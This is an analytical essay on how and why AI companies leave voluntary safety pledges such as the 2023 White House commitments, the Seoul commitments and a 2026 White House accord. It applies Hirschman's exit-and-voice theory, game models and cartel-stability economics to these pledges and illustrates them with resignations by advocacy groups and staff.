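# Leaving voluntary industry safety commitments: when withdrawal is informative and when it is defection

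## What voluntary safety commitments are and how companies leave them

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law requires. A company can make one alone, or several companies can make one together, which is called a pact. Chemical makers, timber buyers and clothing brands had pacts long before AI developers did. The promises have mattered more than usual in AI, partly because the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had no general federal law on the safety of advanced models when the developers made their promises. From 2023 onwards, companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and let outsiders check the work. Some promised to stop development if the safeguards were not ready.

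A company that makes a voluntary safety commitment can also withdraw from it. It may leave because experience has shown the commitment to be useless or harmful, or because it can win customers while its rivals hold back. These two kinds of departure can look much alike from outside, so the remaining companies have to guess the reason. They should fix the commitment if the company left because it found a flaw, but if it left to exploit their restraint, they have reason to punish it or leave too.

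### Four kinds of commitment

The simplest kind of voluntary commitment is a company's own policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, under which it adds safeguards as its models reach defined levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, where the company reports on its promises, separates this policy from the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and with other regulation. The policy is voluntary because Anthropic's leadership can change it at any time, whereas any change to the framework must stay within the law.

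A joint pledge has several signatories and does not require a government's involvement. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, for example, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to work against deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. If one signatory did too little, the others could do little more than complain.

Governments broker other pledges, such as the White House commitments of 2023. Their involvement brings publicity and the prospect of regulation if the promises fail. That pressure can disappear after an election, since the next government may not support the commitments its predecessor brokered.

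Membership of a standards body is an even looser commitment. Shortly after the White House announcement of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum, which aims to advance safety research and develop best practices, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Although the Forum is not a formal standards body like the International Organization for Standardization, whose AI management standard Anthropic is certified against, its members also help write practices that others may later treat as the norm. A member that resigns loses its say in those practices but may not have to change how it builds models.

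### The main joint pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House list in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed that September, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

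The list itself, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

1. to have insiders and outsiders attack the models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and to a model's capacity to copy itself;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
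3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that let whoever holds them run the model;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do;
7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
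8. to build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

An outsider can check some of these commitments, for example by seeing whether a company has published a report on a new model. The last two are so broad that it is hard to imagine anyone noticing if a company broke them.

Two of the general terms bear directly on leaving. First, promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced model". If "current" refers to the date of each release, a company can ship a cheaper model without outside testing and still keep its promise, as long as that model is less powerful than its best one. Second, the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, but under the text no one is responsible for deciding when that has happened. SB 53, for instance,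 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but has no bearing on the watermarking promise. One signatory could conclude in good faith that part of its promise has expired while another concludes that everything still applies, and neither has to tell anyone.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would name the thresholds at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

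The Seoul commitments include a promise to stop, which the White House list does not. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can change them and remain a signatory. The drafters anticipated this, allowing companies' approaches to evolve and having them explain such changes, with reasons, in public updates.

The most recent of the three is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Six executives signed it alongside Trump: Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI, which WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page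 text, which consists mainly of four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
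3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both the internal and the external reviewers and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord's wording is part recommendation and part promise. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted the word "should" before the four layers, but near the end the signatories say they are "committed to doing this". A company that never hired an auditor could cite the first phrase in its defense, while its critics could cite the second. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor.

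*Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Accord set no penalties and, at first, no timeline. It also relays accounts from Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg conceived and circulated the draft and Huang gathered support for it. If so, the Accord is as much an industry pledge signed by a president as one brokered by a government. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists other guests who did not sign, including the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir, but does not give their reasons.

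The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* treats this as possibly the most important part, because competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to hold back product quality and the pace of improvement. It is unclear whether the clause on meetings would protect anyone in court. The legal risk gives a company a reason to leave a pact even if it thinks the pact is sound and isn't trying to win customers.

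The commitments had no deadlines until members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, so a signatory could do nothing before then without missing one. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. These dates give outsiders something to check, but the companies agreed to announce only the process for internal controls, so a company could hire an auditor, or fail to, without the public knowing.

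None of the three pledges appears to contain a procedure for withdrawal. The 2023 White House list has only a loose expiry condition. The Seoul text's rule on public updates applies to a signatory that changes its approach, but not to one that leaves. Press accounts that quote the Accord at length show no exit clause. International treaties often include a withdrawal procedure. A country that leaves the Paris climate agreement must notify the United Nations in writing, and its departure takes effect a year later at the earliest, which gives the other parties time to respond. An AI company leaving one of these pledges has no office to notify and no notice period to serve, so it can choose how visible its departure will be.

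### Six ways out

That freedom is the reason for separating the ways out by what an observer gets to see.

| Way out | Who hears of it | When | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal withdrawal | The other signatories, the sponsor or secretariat if there is one, usually the press | On the day of the announcement, or earlier if the pact requires notice | A dated statement, often with reasons; a name gone from the list |
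| Threat to withdraw | Whoever can change the terms; the public only if the company wants outside pressure | Before any change in conduct | A demand, if the threat is public; otherwise nothing |
| Rewriting one's own policy | Anyone who reads the new version | On publication, which may come after the decision it serves | The difference between the old text and the new, provided someone kept the old one |
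| Refusing a new version | The drafters, and anyone who compares the two lists of names | When the others sign | A signature on the old text and none on the new |
| Letting a pledge lapse | Nobody, unless someone asks | At the end of a fixed term, or at no particular time | Progress reports that stop; vague answers to direct questions |
| Silent non-compliance | Nobody outside the company | At no announced time; discovery may take months or never come | Missed deadlines, missing reports, leaks, an auditor's findings |

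Only some of these are exits in the strict sense. A company exits when it ends its adherence to a commitment, either by formally withdrawing or by removing the promise from its own policy. A company that threatens to leave is still a participant and is still bargaining. A company that silently fails to comply has not exited either, because it remains on the list of signatories and keeps any credit that brings.

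A company can leave a commitment by rewriting it only when the commitment is in the company's own policy, and it can present almost any such change as routine maintenance. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "designed to evolve" and revised it in February 2026. To tell whether a revision is an exit, a reader has to compare the versions and check whether a promise was removed or only reworded.

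A lapse is even harder to identify. In November 2024, with Trump about to return to office, a reporter for FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments whether they would keep to them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration that, as published, did not answer the question. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article carries no reply from the remaining seven. None of the sixteen announced that it was leaving, and only three plainly indicated that they were staying. The other thirteen cannot be counted as exits, since a company can have many reasons for not praising an outgoing president's programme to a journalist in the weeks after an election.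 But sixteen months after the first signatures, an outsider who asked directly could not find out from most signatories whether they still considered the promises binding.

Silent non-compliance leaves even fewer traces, so detecting it depends heavily on people inside the company. Anthropic lets employees anonymously report possible violations of its scaling policy, and it submits its regular risk reports to outside reviewers. Such arrangements make a quiet breach more likely to be discovered, if the company runs them honestly. The 2023 list includes no such checks, and later outside reviews found that companies had kept some of its promises better than others.

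Overlap between the pledges also complicates all six rows. Anthropic notes that their core requirements have much in common. A company that leaves one pledge may still be committed to nearly the same conduct under another, in which case leaving changes little except the list of signatories.

### Never joining

Declining to sign a commitment is different from leaving one, although the two tend to be treated alike in headlines. The clearest cases of declining come from the European Union, where the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and the code offers one accepted way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained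 of legal uncertainties and of measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright provisions.

Neither company dropped a restraint it had promised under the code, and no other signatory had been relying on a promise from them. Both were still bound by the Act, so Meta had to show compliance by other means, as did xAI for transparency and copyright. The commitments Meta had signed earlier in Washington and Seoul also remained in place.

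An observer can also infer less from a refusal than from an exit. A company that exits once judged the promise worth making and now does not, so one can ask what changed. A refusal involves no earlier commitment to compare against, and Meta may have disliked the idea from the start. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because by accepting one chapter the company showed that it objected to the other two. Meta rejected all three, so its own statement is the only evidence of which parts it objected to.

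Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. Both signed the White House list in 2023 but did not sign the Accord in 2026. They refused a new version of their commitments if the Accord replaced the earlier list, but never joined at all if it is a separate pledge. The separate-pledge reading fits better because the passages that Republic World quotes don't mention the 2023 commitments. On that reading, the two companies' 2023 promises still stand on paper. xAI, by contrast, backed the Accord, but FedScoop noted in 2024 that nobody had publicly identified it as a signatory of the earlier list. The other five companies behind the Accord had all signed that list.

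### Exit, defection and information

Defection means dropping a promised restraint, openly or secretly, to gain from others who keep theirs. An informative exit gives observers reason to change their beliefs about the company that leaves, the pact, or the danger the pact addresses. The same exit can be both, because a company that takes advantage of others' restraint may still reveal something to observers by leaving.

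Suppose five developers promise to hold back any model that can break into hospital networks unaided until the hospitals have patched their systems. One of them trains such a model, announces that it is leaving the pledge, and starts selling the model. The other four and the hospitals had thought such a model was years away. The exit is informative, even though the company profits from it, because the others learn that the model already exists and the hospitals can start patching immediately. It is also a defection, because the company takes customers from the other four by selling what they all promised to hold back.

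The developer could also withdraw without defecting. If it left the pledge but withheld the model, explaining that patches will never be enough, observers would learn something and nobody would lose business to it. If it instead stayed in the pledge and quietly sold the model to a few clients, it would be defecting without withdrawing, and the hospitals would learn nothing until the first break-in.

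Defection also requires other companies to be holding back. A company that weakens a policy no rival ever matched may be breaking its word to employees, customers or the public, but it isn't exploiting any restraint by competitors. The charge of defection is stronger when rivals have adopted similar limits and kept them.

For leaving to count as defection, the commitment must also have required something the company would not have done anyway. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the 2023 promises were broad and not "game-changing", and the Center for AI Safety found that the Accord's four layers go little further than what the leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said that they would embed outside evaluators. If either company quit the Accord but kept the evaluators, its withdrawal would not be defection.

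## The theory of exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it by complaint, argument or bargaining (voice). Hirschman thought economists neglected voice and political scientists neglected exit. As an example of economists neglecting voice, he cited Milton Friedman, who wanted to give parents school vouchers so that they could express their opinion of a school by withdrawing their children. Hirschman replied that someone less well trained in economics might suppose "the direct way of expressing views is to express them", as the political scientist Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously*.

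Exit is quick and needs nobody else's agreement, but managers who see members leaving may not learn why. A complaint can name the fault and suggest a remedy, though it takes effort and usually achieves little unless others join in.

### Why the members who care most may leave first

Hirschman noticed that a rise in price first drives away the customers who barely thought the product worth buying, while a fall in quality may first drive away those who value quality most, if they can find something better elsewhere, even at a higher price. These customers would also have complained hardest. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The railway could rely on public money, and the customers it served worst, who were the most likely to have fought for improvements, moved their goods to the roads.

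Public schools can decline in the same way. As Schoppa explains Hirschman's argument, if the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the officials who run the public ones may even enjoy the quiet. Hirschman later compared exit and voice to a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through one outlet is no longer available at the other.

A safety pact could lose its most careful members if members start accepting audits from auditors who never find anything wrong. The company with the strictest practices gains least from sharing a label with the others, and it can publish its own audits instead. Once it leaves, the remaining members have little reason to press for better auditors.

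The order reverses if the pact is getting stricter. Then the company that finds the restraint most burdensome has the strongest reason to leave, and its departure may make it easier for the others to agree. Hirschman's warning therefore applies to pacts in decline, and only when the careful company has somewhere better to go.

### Loyalty, threats and boycotts

Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that keeps members inside after they would otherwise have left. This gives them time to seek change through voice. It also makes a threat of exit more effective, because a loyal member stays long enough to give a warning instead of leaving at the first disappointment, and others know it does not leave lightly. But the attachment must have a limit, because the others can ignore a company's threats if they believe it will stay whatever happens.

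The political theorist Brian Barry objected that Hirschman could use loyalty to explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that exit and voice are separate decisions, because a member can complain or keep quiet whether it leaves or stays. Staying silent in a failing pact is therefore as much a choice as resigning, though it attracts less notice.

A boycott falls between exit and voice. Boycotters stop dealing with a company but make clear that they will come back if it changes. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's buses in 1955 and returned a year later, after the courts had ended segregated seating. A company in a safety pact could similarly suspend its participation until the members agree on independent auditors. The other members would then know what would bring it back, and they would have more to gain by agreeing than if it had resigned for good.

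### When leaving does not end the exposure

All of this assumes that a customer who leaves also escapes the problem. Someone who switches to another make of car is no longer affected by how badly the first one runs. Hirschman saw that this assumption fails for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who don't help produce them, and for what he called public evils. Parents who choose a private school still live among people educated in the public schools, so the quality of those schools continues to affect them.

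Hirschman therefore concluded that members who can escape an organisation's effects by leaving need only compare life inside with life outside. Members who will still be affected after they leave must also consider whether leaving will make those effects worse. If it will, they can have good reason to stay in an organisation they dislike. This argument applies only to members with enough influence for their departure to matter. Hirschman also recognised that it can keep people in too long. The worse an organisation becomes, the more dangerous any further decline looks and the stronger the case for staying appears, so people can reason this way for years while their presence prevents nothing.

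Hirschman also concluded that someone who still cares about an organisation's results has no reason to leave quietly. That person will tend to resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside, which makes exit a way of using voice.

An AI company that leaves a safety pact is in much the same position as the parents, because the remaining members' failures can still harm it. Suppose it resigns because the other members test their models carelessly, and a year later one of those models shuts down a payments network. Customers may cancel contracts with every AI supplier, insurers may raise premiums across the industry, and legislators may impose emergency rules that also bind the company that resigned. Its exit may even have made the accident more likely if its engineers had been the ones who noticed faults in other members' tests.

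A company that influences how other members of a safety pact test their systems has a reason to stay, or at least to share what it knows when it leaves, because leaving could increase the risk it faces from them. The reason is weaker for a company that never influenced the others' testing, since it faces the same risk whether it stays or leaves.

### The game of exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman wrote without a formal model, which left open exactly when a complaint should work. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned his framework into a game between a citizen and a government. The government has taken a benefit from the citizen, such as money through a new tax, and the benefit's value is set at 1. The citizen can leave, complain or accept the loss. If she complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores her. If it ignores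 her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

The outcome depends on three other quantities. *E* is the citizen's payoff from leaving, where staying and accepting the loss is worth 0. *L* is what the government gains from keeping her, such as her political support or future investment. *c* is how much complaining reduces her payoff. Both *L* and *c* are positive. The table replaces the citizen with a member company and the government with a secretariat that controls a pact's terms.

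| What happens | Member receives | Secretariat receives |
|---|---|---|
| The member leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| The member stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| The member complains and the secretariat gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| The member complains, is ignored and leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| The member complains, is ignored and stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

Solving the game starts with the last move. A member whose complaint has failed will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If *E* is zero or less, the secretariat knows that the member will stay anyway, so it keeps both the benefit and the member and receives 1 + *L*. If *E* is greater than 0, the secretariat must either give way and receive *L* or lose the member and receive 1. It gives way only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning that it values the member more than the benefit it took. Clark and colleagues call a government with *L*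 greater than 1 dependent and any other autonomous.

Voice therefore requires that the member would really leave and that the secretariat would mind losing it. Even then, the member will complain only if a successful complaint, worth 1 − *c*, is at least as good for it as leaving immediately. The invented numbers below show the possible outcomes when *c*, the member's loss from complaining, is fixed at 0.2.

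| *E* | *L* | What the member does | Result for member and secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Complains, and the secretariat gives way | 0.8 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Leaves at once, because a complaint would fail | 0.5 and 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | Stays silent, because the secretariat knows it cannot afford to leave | 0 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | Leaves at once, although a complaint would have worked | 0.9 and 1 |

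The last row shows Hirschman's problem of the early leaver. The secretariat would rather have given way than lost the member, but the member found leaving so attractive that it left without complaining first.

Clark and colleagues explain loyalty differently from Hirschman. In their game, a member stays silent because it has no good alternative, not out of affection. Hirschman also wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging how well voice might work, whereas in the game voice works because the other side expects an exit. Clark and colleagues' example is East Germany, whose citizens had seemed loyal for decades. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans a way out, and they were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The government's eventual retreat showed that it had depended on its citizens.

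In an extended version of the model, the government first decides whether to take the benefit. If it depends on a citizen who has a good alternative, it leaves her alone, so the most powerful citizens never have to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 per cent of the country's stock market, whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Similarly, a pact's most influential member may never have publicly objected to anything, because the others drafted the terms to suit it.

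In both versions, each side knows the other's position. If instead the secretariat is unsure whether a member has a real alternative to staying, a member without one can sometimes win a concession by complaining as if it had one. If the member is unsure whether the secretariat needs it, it may complain to one that doesn't, be ignored, and then leave. Some members will avoid that risk by leaving without complaining, even where the secretariat would have made a concession.

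### A pact with nobody in charge

The exit and voice game requires a player who can respond to a complaint. The White House Accord of 2026 has six signatories and, as far as its published terms show, no secretariat that can change those terms. A company that objected to them would have to persuade the other five signatories.

Suppose a company threatens to leave a safety commitment, and its five partners could satisfy it by paying for a shared testing laboratory at a total cost of 1. Each partner values keeping the company at 0.6. Together they value it at 3, so as a group they depend on it. But no partner would pay for the laboratory alone, because that would mean spending 1 to gain 0.6. Splitting the bill equally would cost each partner 0.2 and leave them all better off, yet each would do better still if the other four paid. The partners could therefore fail to fund the laboratory even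 though the company's threat is credible and they all want it to stay.

Clark and colleagues assume that citizens who need to act together have either solved their collective action problem or never had one. In a pact without a central authority, the companies that must respond also face this problem.

The game also leaves out Hirschman's point about public goods, but *E* can be adjusted to include it. Let *g* be what a company gains by acting independently, and *d* the extra loss it expects from accidents that its departure makes more likely. Its payoff from leaving is then *g* − *d*. If *g* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.7, the payoff is −0.2 and the company's threat to leave is not credible. *d* excludes accidents that would happen anyway, because the company suffers from them whether it stays or leaves. The extra accidents would also hurt the other members, so the same danger that weakens the company's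 threat makes them keener to keep it. If they cannot tell how large *d* is for the company, it may be able to bluff.

Schoppa objects more broadly that the game treats politics as a fight over a fixed pie, in which one side can move the other only if it has the power to harm it. But leaders sometimes go wrong without meaning to, and a complaint then helps them by showing what is wrong. Hirschman had this kind of decline in mind, since he treated it as an accident that managers would want to correct. If one company discovers that a test everybody uses misses a dangerous ability, the rest may fix the test without being threatened. They are less likely to listen if the fix would delay their products, and the game is a better guide to that case.

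Schoppa also argues that people can gain power from having no way out, because when everyone is trapped, everyone has a reason to organise. He borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. People cannot do without water or easily find a cheaper supply, so the increase may bring them all into the streets. Long membership also builds personal ties, which help people persuade one another to take part. On this view, voice works when leaving is very easy, because the threat to leave is real, and when leaving is impossible, because people unite. It works worst in between, where some members can leave and the rest cannot do much.

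Safety pledges in AI probably sit in that middle range. A company can leave without notice or penalty, but leaving may harm its reputation and its relations with regulators, and it remains exposed to other companies' accidents. Six companies are also few enough to negotiate directly, unlike a city's water customers, so organising should be easier than in Medina's story. But they lack a body that can hold them to an agreement.

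### When a vote achieves more than a departure

A company's shareholders and customers also choose between exit and voice. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two when companies harm outsiders and some people care about the social effects of their own actions. Exit here means selling a company's shares or boycotting its products, and voice means shareholders voting or pressing management to change.

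"Exit versus Voice" finds that voice achieves the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible. Exit does so only if everybody is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit is more effective than voice, although neither generally achieves the best outcome.

Even slight concern for others can be enough to make a shareholder vote for preventing harm, because a vote commits the whole company while each shareholder bears only a small part of the cost. Take a company with a million equal shareholders that could prevent $100 million of harm by spending $60 million. A shareholder whose vote decided the matter would lose $60, and everyone else together would gain about $40 million after the other shareholders' losses. If she gave other people's gains just one hundred-thousandth of the weight of her own, she would value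 that at about $400 and vote for the spending. Selling her shares would have very little effect, because a buyer who cares only about the return would take her place at nearly the same price. She would also give up an investment she wanted, so she would sell only if she cared a great deal about that small effect.

In the working paper, Broccardo and colleagues showed that exit can produce a worse result than if everyone had been purely selfish, because people's individual reasons for joining an exit do not match its value to society.

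The advantage of voice depends on whether shareholders' votes can bind management. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so the other investors can't outvote him, however responsible they are. They can only try to persuade him or sell their shares.

Applying the result to a pact requires more care, because a pact has few members and each pays a large part of the cost. Suppose that a safeguard would cost each of six companies $10 million and, if all six adopted it, prevent $100 million of harm to the public. If one company had the deciding vote in a binding ballot, voting in favour would cost it $10 million and give everyone else a net gain of $50 million, after subtracting the other five companies' costs. It would vote in favour if it valued others' gains at least a fifth as much as its own. A company that adopted the safeguard alone would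 pay the same $10 million but prevent at most about $17 million of harm, so it would have to value others' gains about three fifths as much as its own, or more if its customers moved to less careful rivals.

A binding vote would thus make restraint easier for a moderately responsible company, though not nearly as easy as it is for a small shareholder. The main AI pledges do not appear to provide for such votes. A company that wants stricter terms has to persuade its rivals one by one or adopt those terms alone, and it faces the same choice if it leaves the pledge.

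### Access Now's resignation

A civil-society member of an industry body is in a weaker position than a company, because it has no models to withhold. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit where companies, researchers and campaigners could work out good practice together. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020.

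In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking. It supported dialogue but had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. The group had also come to favour an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, which went further than the Partnership's approach.

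In the game's terms, Access Now had a credible exit, since it could campaign just as well from outside. The companies did not depend on it much. A campaigning group gives an industry body some legitimacy, which Clark and colleagues count as part of *L*, but the Partnership had many other non-profit members that did the same. By its own account, Access Now had tried voice and found it ineffective. That fits the version of the game in which a member complains without knowing how little the other side needs it, and then leaves.

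After Access Now resigned, the Partnership continued with its large corporate members. Access Now kept campaigning, and in June 2021 it joined Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others in an open letter calling for a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions. Many groups had campaigned for such limits, so we cannot attribute them to Access Now's resignation.

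By leaving, Access Now could withdraw its name, tell outsiders how little influence it had found as a member, and argue for a ban without seeming to endorse a body that did not call for one. Leaving gave it no power to make companies consult civil society or stop selling facial recognition. The campaigners who remained also lost an ally within the organization, as Hirschman would have expected.

### Staff who resign and speak

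Employees know things that campaigning groups usually don't, such as whether a promised test took place or how much computing power a safety team actually received. Some resign to speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss its dangers without considering the effect on his employer.

Hirschman had examined the opposite case, in which American officials opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters and listened politely, but discounted what they said because everyone already knew what it would be. Each could believe he was doing some good by staying. Hirschman thought a public resignation might have achieved more because it was so rare.

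But a resignation also removes a critic from the company. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control future systems more capable than people. He wrote publicly that the company had been putting new products ahead of safety. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. The public learned of a dispute it might otherwise have missed, but the staff who shared Leike's worries lost their most senior advocates. His statement alone did not prove that OpenAI had broken a particular promise, because it was more about priorities and resources than specific breaches.

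Departing staff had more visible success in lowering the cost of speaking, the *c* in the game. That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements and create anonymous channels for reporting risks. OpenAI may have moved so quickly because it could grant this kind of demand without delaying any model.

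Some researchers who leave an AI company join a competitor or start one, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did. A single researcher rarely has much leverage over the models themselves, because the company can usually replace one person. A whole workforce is much harder to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and OpenAI could hardly have operated without them. Altman was back within days. The employees had shown that they could force a change at the top of the company, but they used the threat to restore Altman and did not ask for any new safety commitment.

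## When leaving pays: pact size, detection and punishment

In the exit and voice game, a member's payoff from leaving was a fixed number. In a real pact, it depends mostly on what the other members do next. If they keep restraining themselves, the company that left still benefits from the added safety without having to restrain itself, but it loses that safety if they stop. Economists first analyzed this problem in cartels, whose members agree to sell less to keep the price high.

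### Why anyone stays in a cartel

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and the rest stay outside. The outsiders sell at the cartel's high price but produce as much as they like, so each always earns more than a member. The economist George Stigler had noticed this problem in 1950, writing that a merger's organiser gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

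A member does not always gain by leaving, even when outsiders earn more. A firm that leaves starts producing freely, which pushes the price down, so it earns less than the outsiders did before it left. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, after allowing for that fall in price. It is externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining.

D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one cartel size that is stable in both senses. If firms join one at a time for as long as joining is profitable, eventually no other firm wants to join. The last firm to join doesn't want to leave either, because leaving would return it to the less profitable position it just gave up.

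In their numerical example, only a cartel of three is stable, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With six firms, each member makes a profit of about 0.133 and would make about 0.132 if it left. Each outsider makes about 0.142 and would make about 0.141 if it joined. In a large industry, such a cartel achieves little because three firms can hardly move the price.

### Six firms and a safety pact

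No outside authority can enforce most treaties, so a treaty must give its members enough reason to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the idea of a stable cartel to this problem, and the same reasoning fits a voluntary safety pact.

Suppose six AI developers could each hold back risky models until outsiders have tested them. A firm that does so gives each of the six firms, including itself, a benefit of 1, because an accident at one firm can hurt them all. It also loses 2.5 from delayed sales. If *k* firms do this, each of those firms receives *k* − 2.5 and each of the others receives *k*.

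Each firm receives 3.5 if all six stay in the pact, compared with 0 if nobody holds back. A firm that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 that its own restraint brought it, so it receives 5 if the other five continue. Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, though people disagree about whether competition among AI developers takes this form.

Members will keep restraining themselves only if they are better off than they would be with no restraint at all, which requires at least three members. The table shows the results for pacts of different sizes.

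| Members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | A member that leaves would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | no outsiders | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, because neither restrains itself | 0 | 0 |

The three-member pact is the only stable one among those that produce any restraint. No member gains by leaving. If one left, the other two would each receive −0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fourth firm wouldn't join, because it receives 3 as an outsider and would receive 1.5 as a member. Larger pacts lose members because enough firms would continue the restraint after one left.

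With three members, the six firms receive a total of 10.5, half of the 21 they would receive if all of them held back. Each member gets 0.5 and each outsider gets 3, so every firm would prefer that the others hold back, and the theory doesn't determine which three will.

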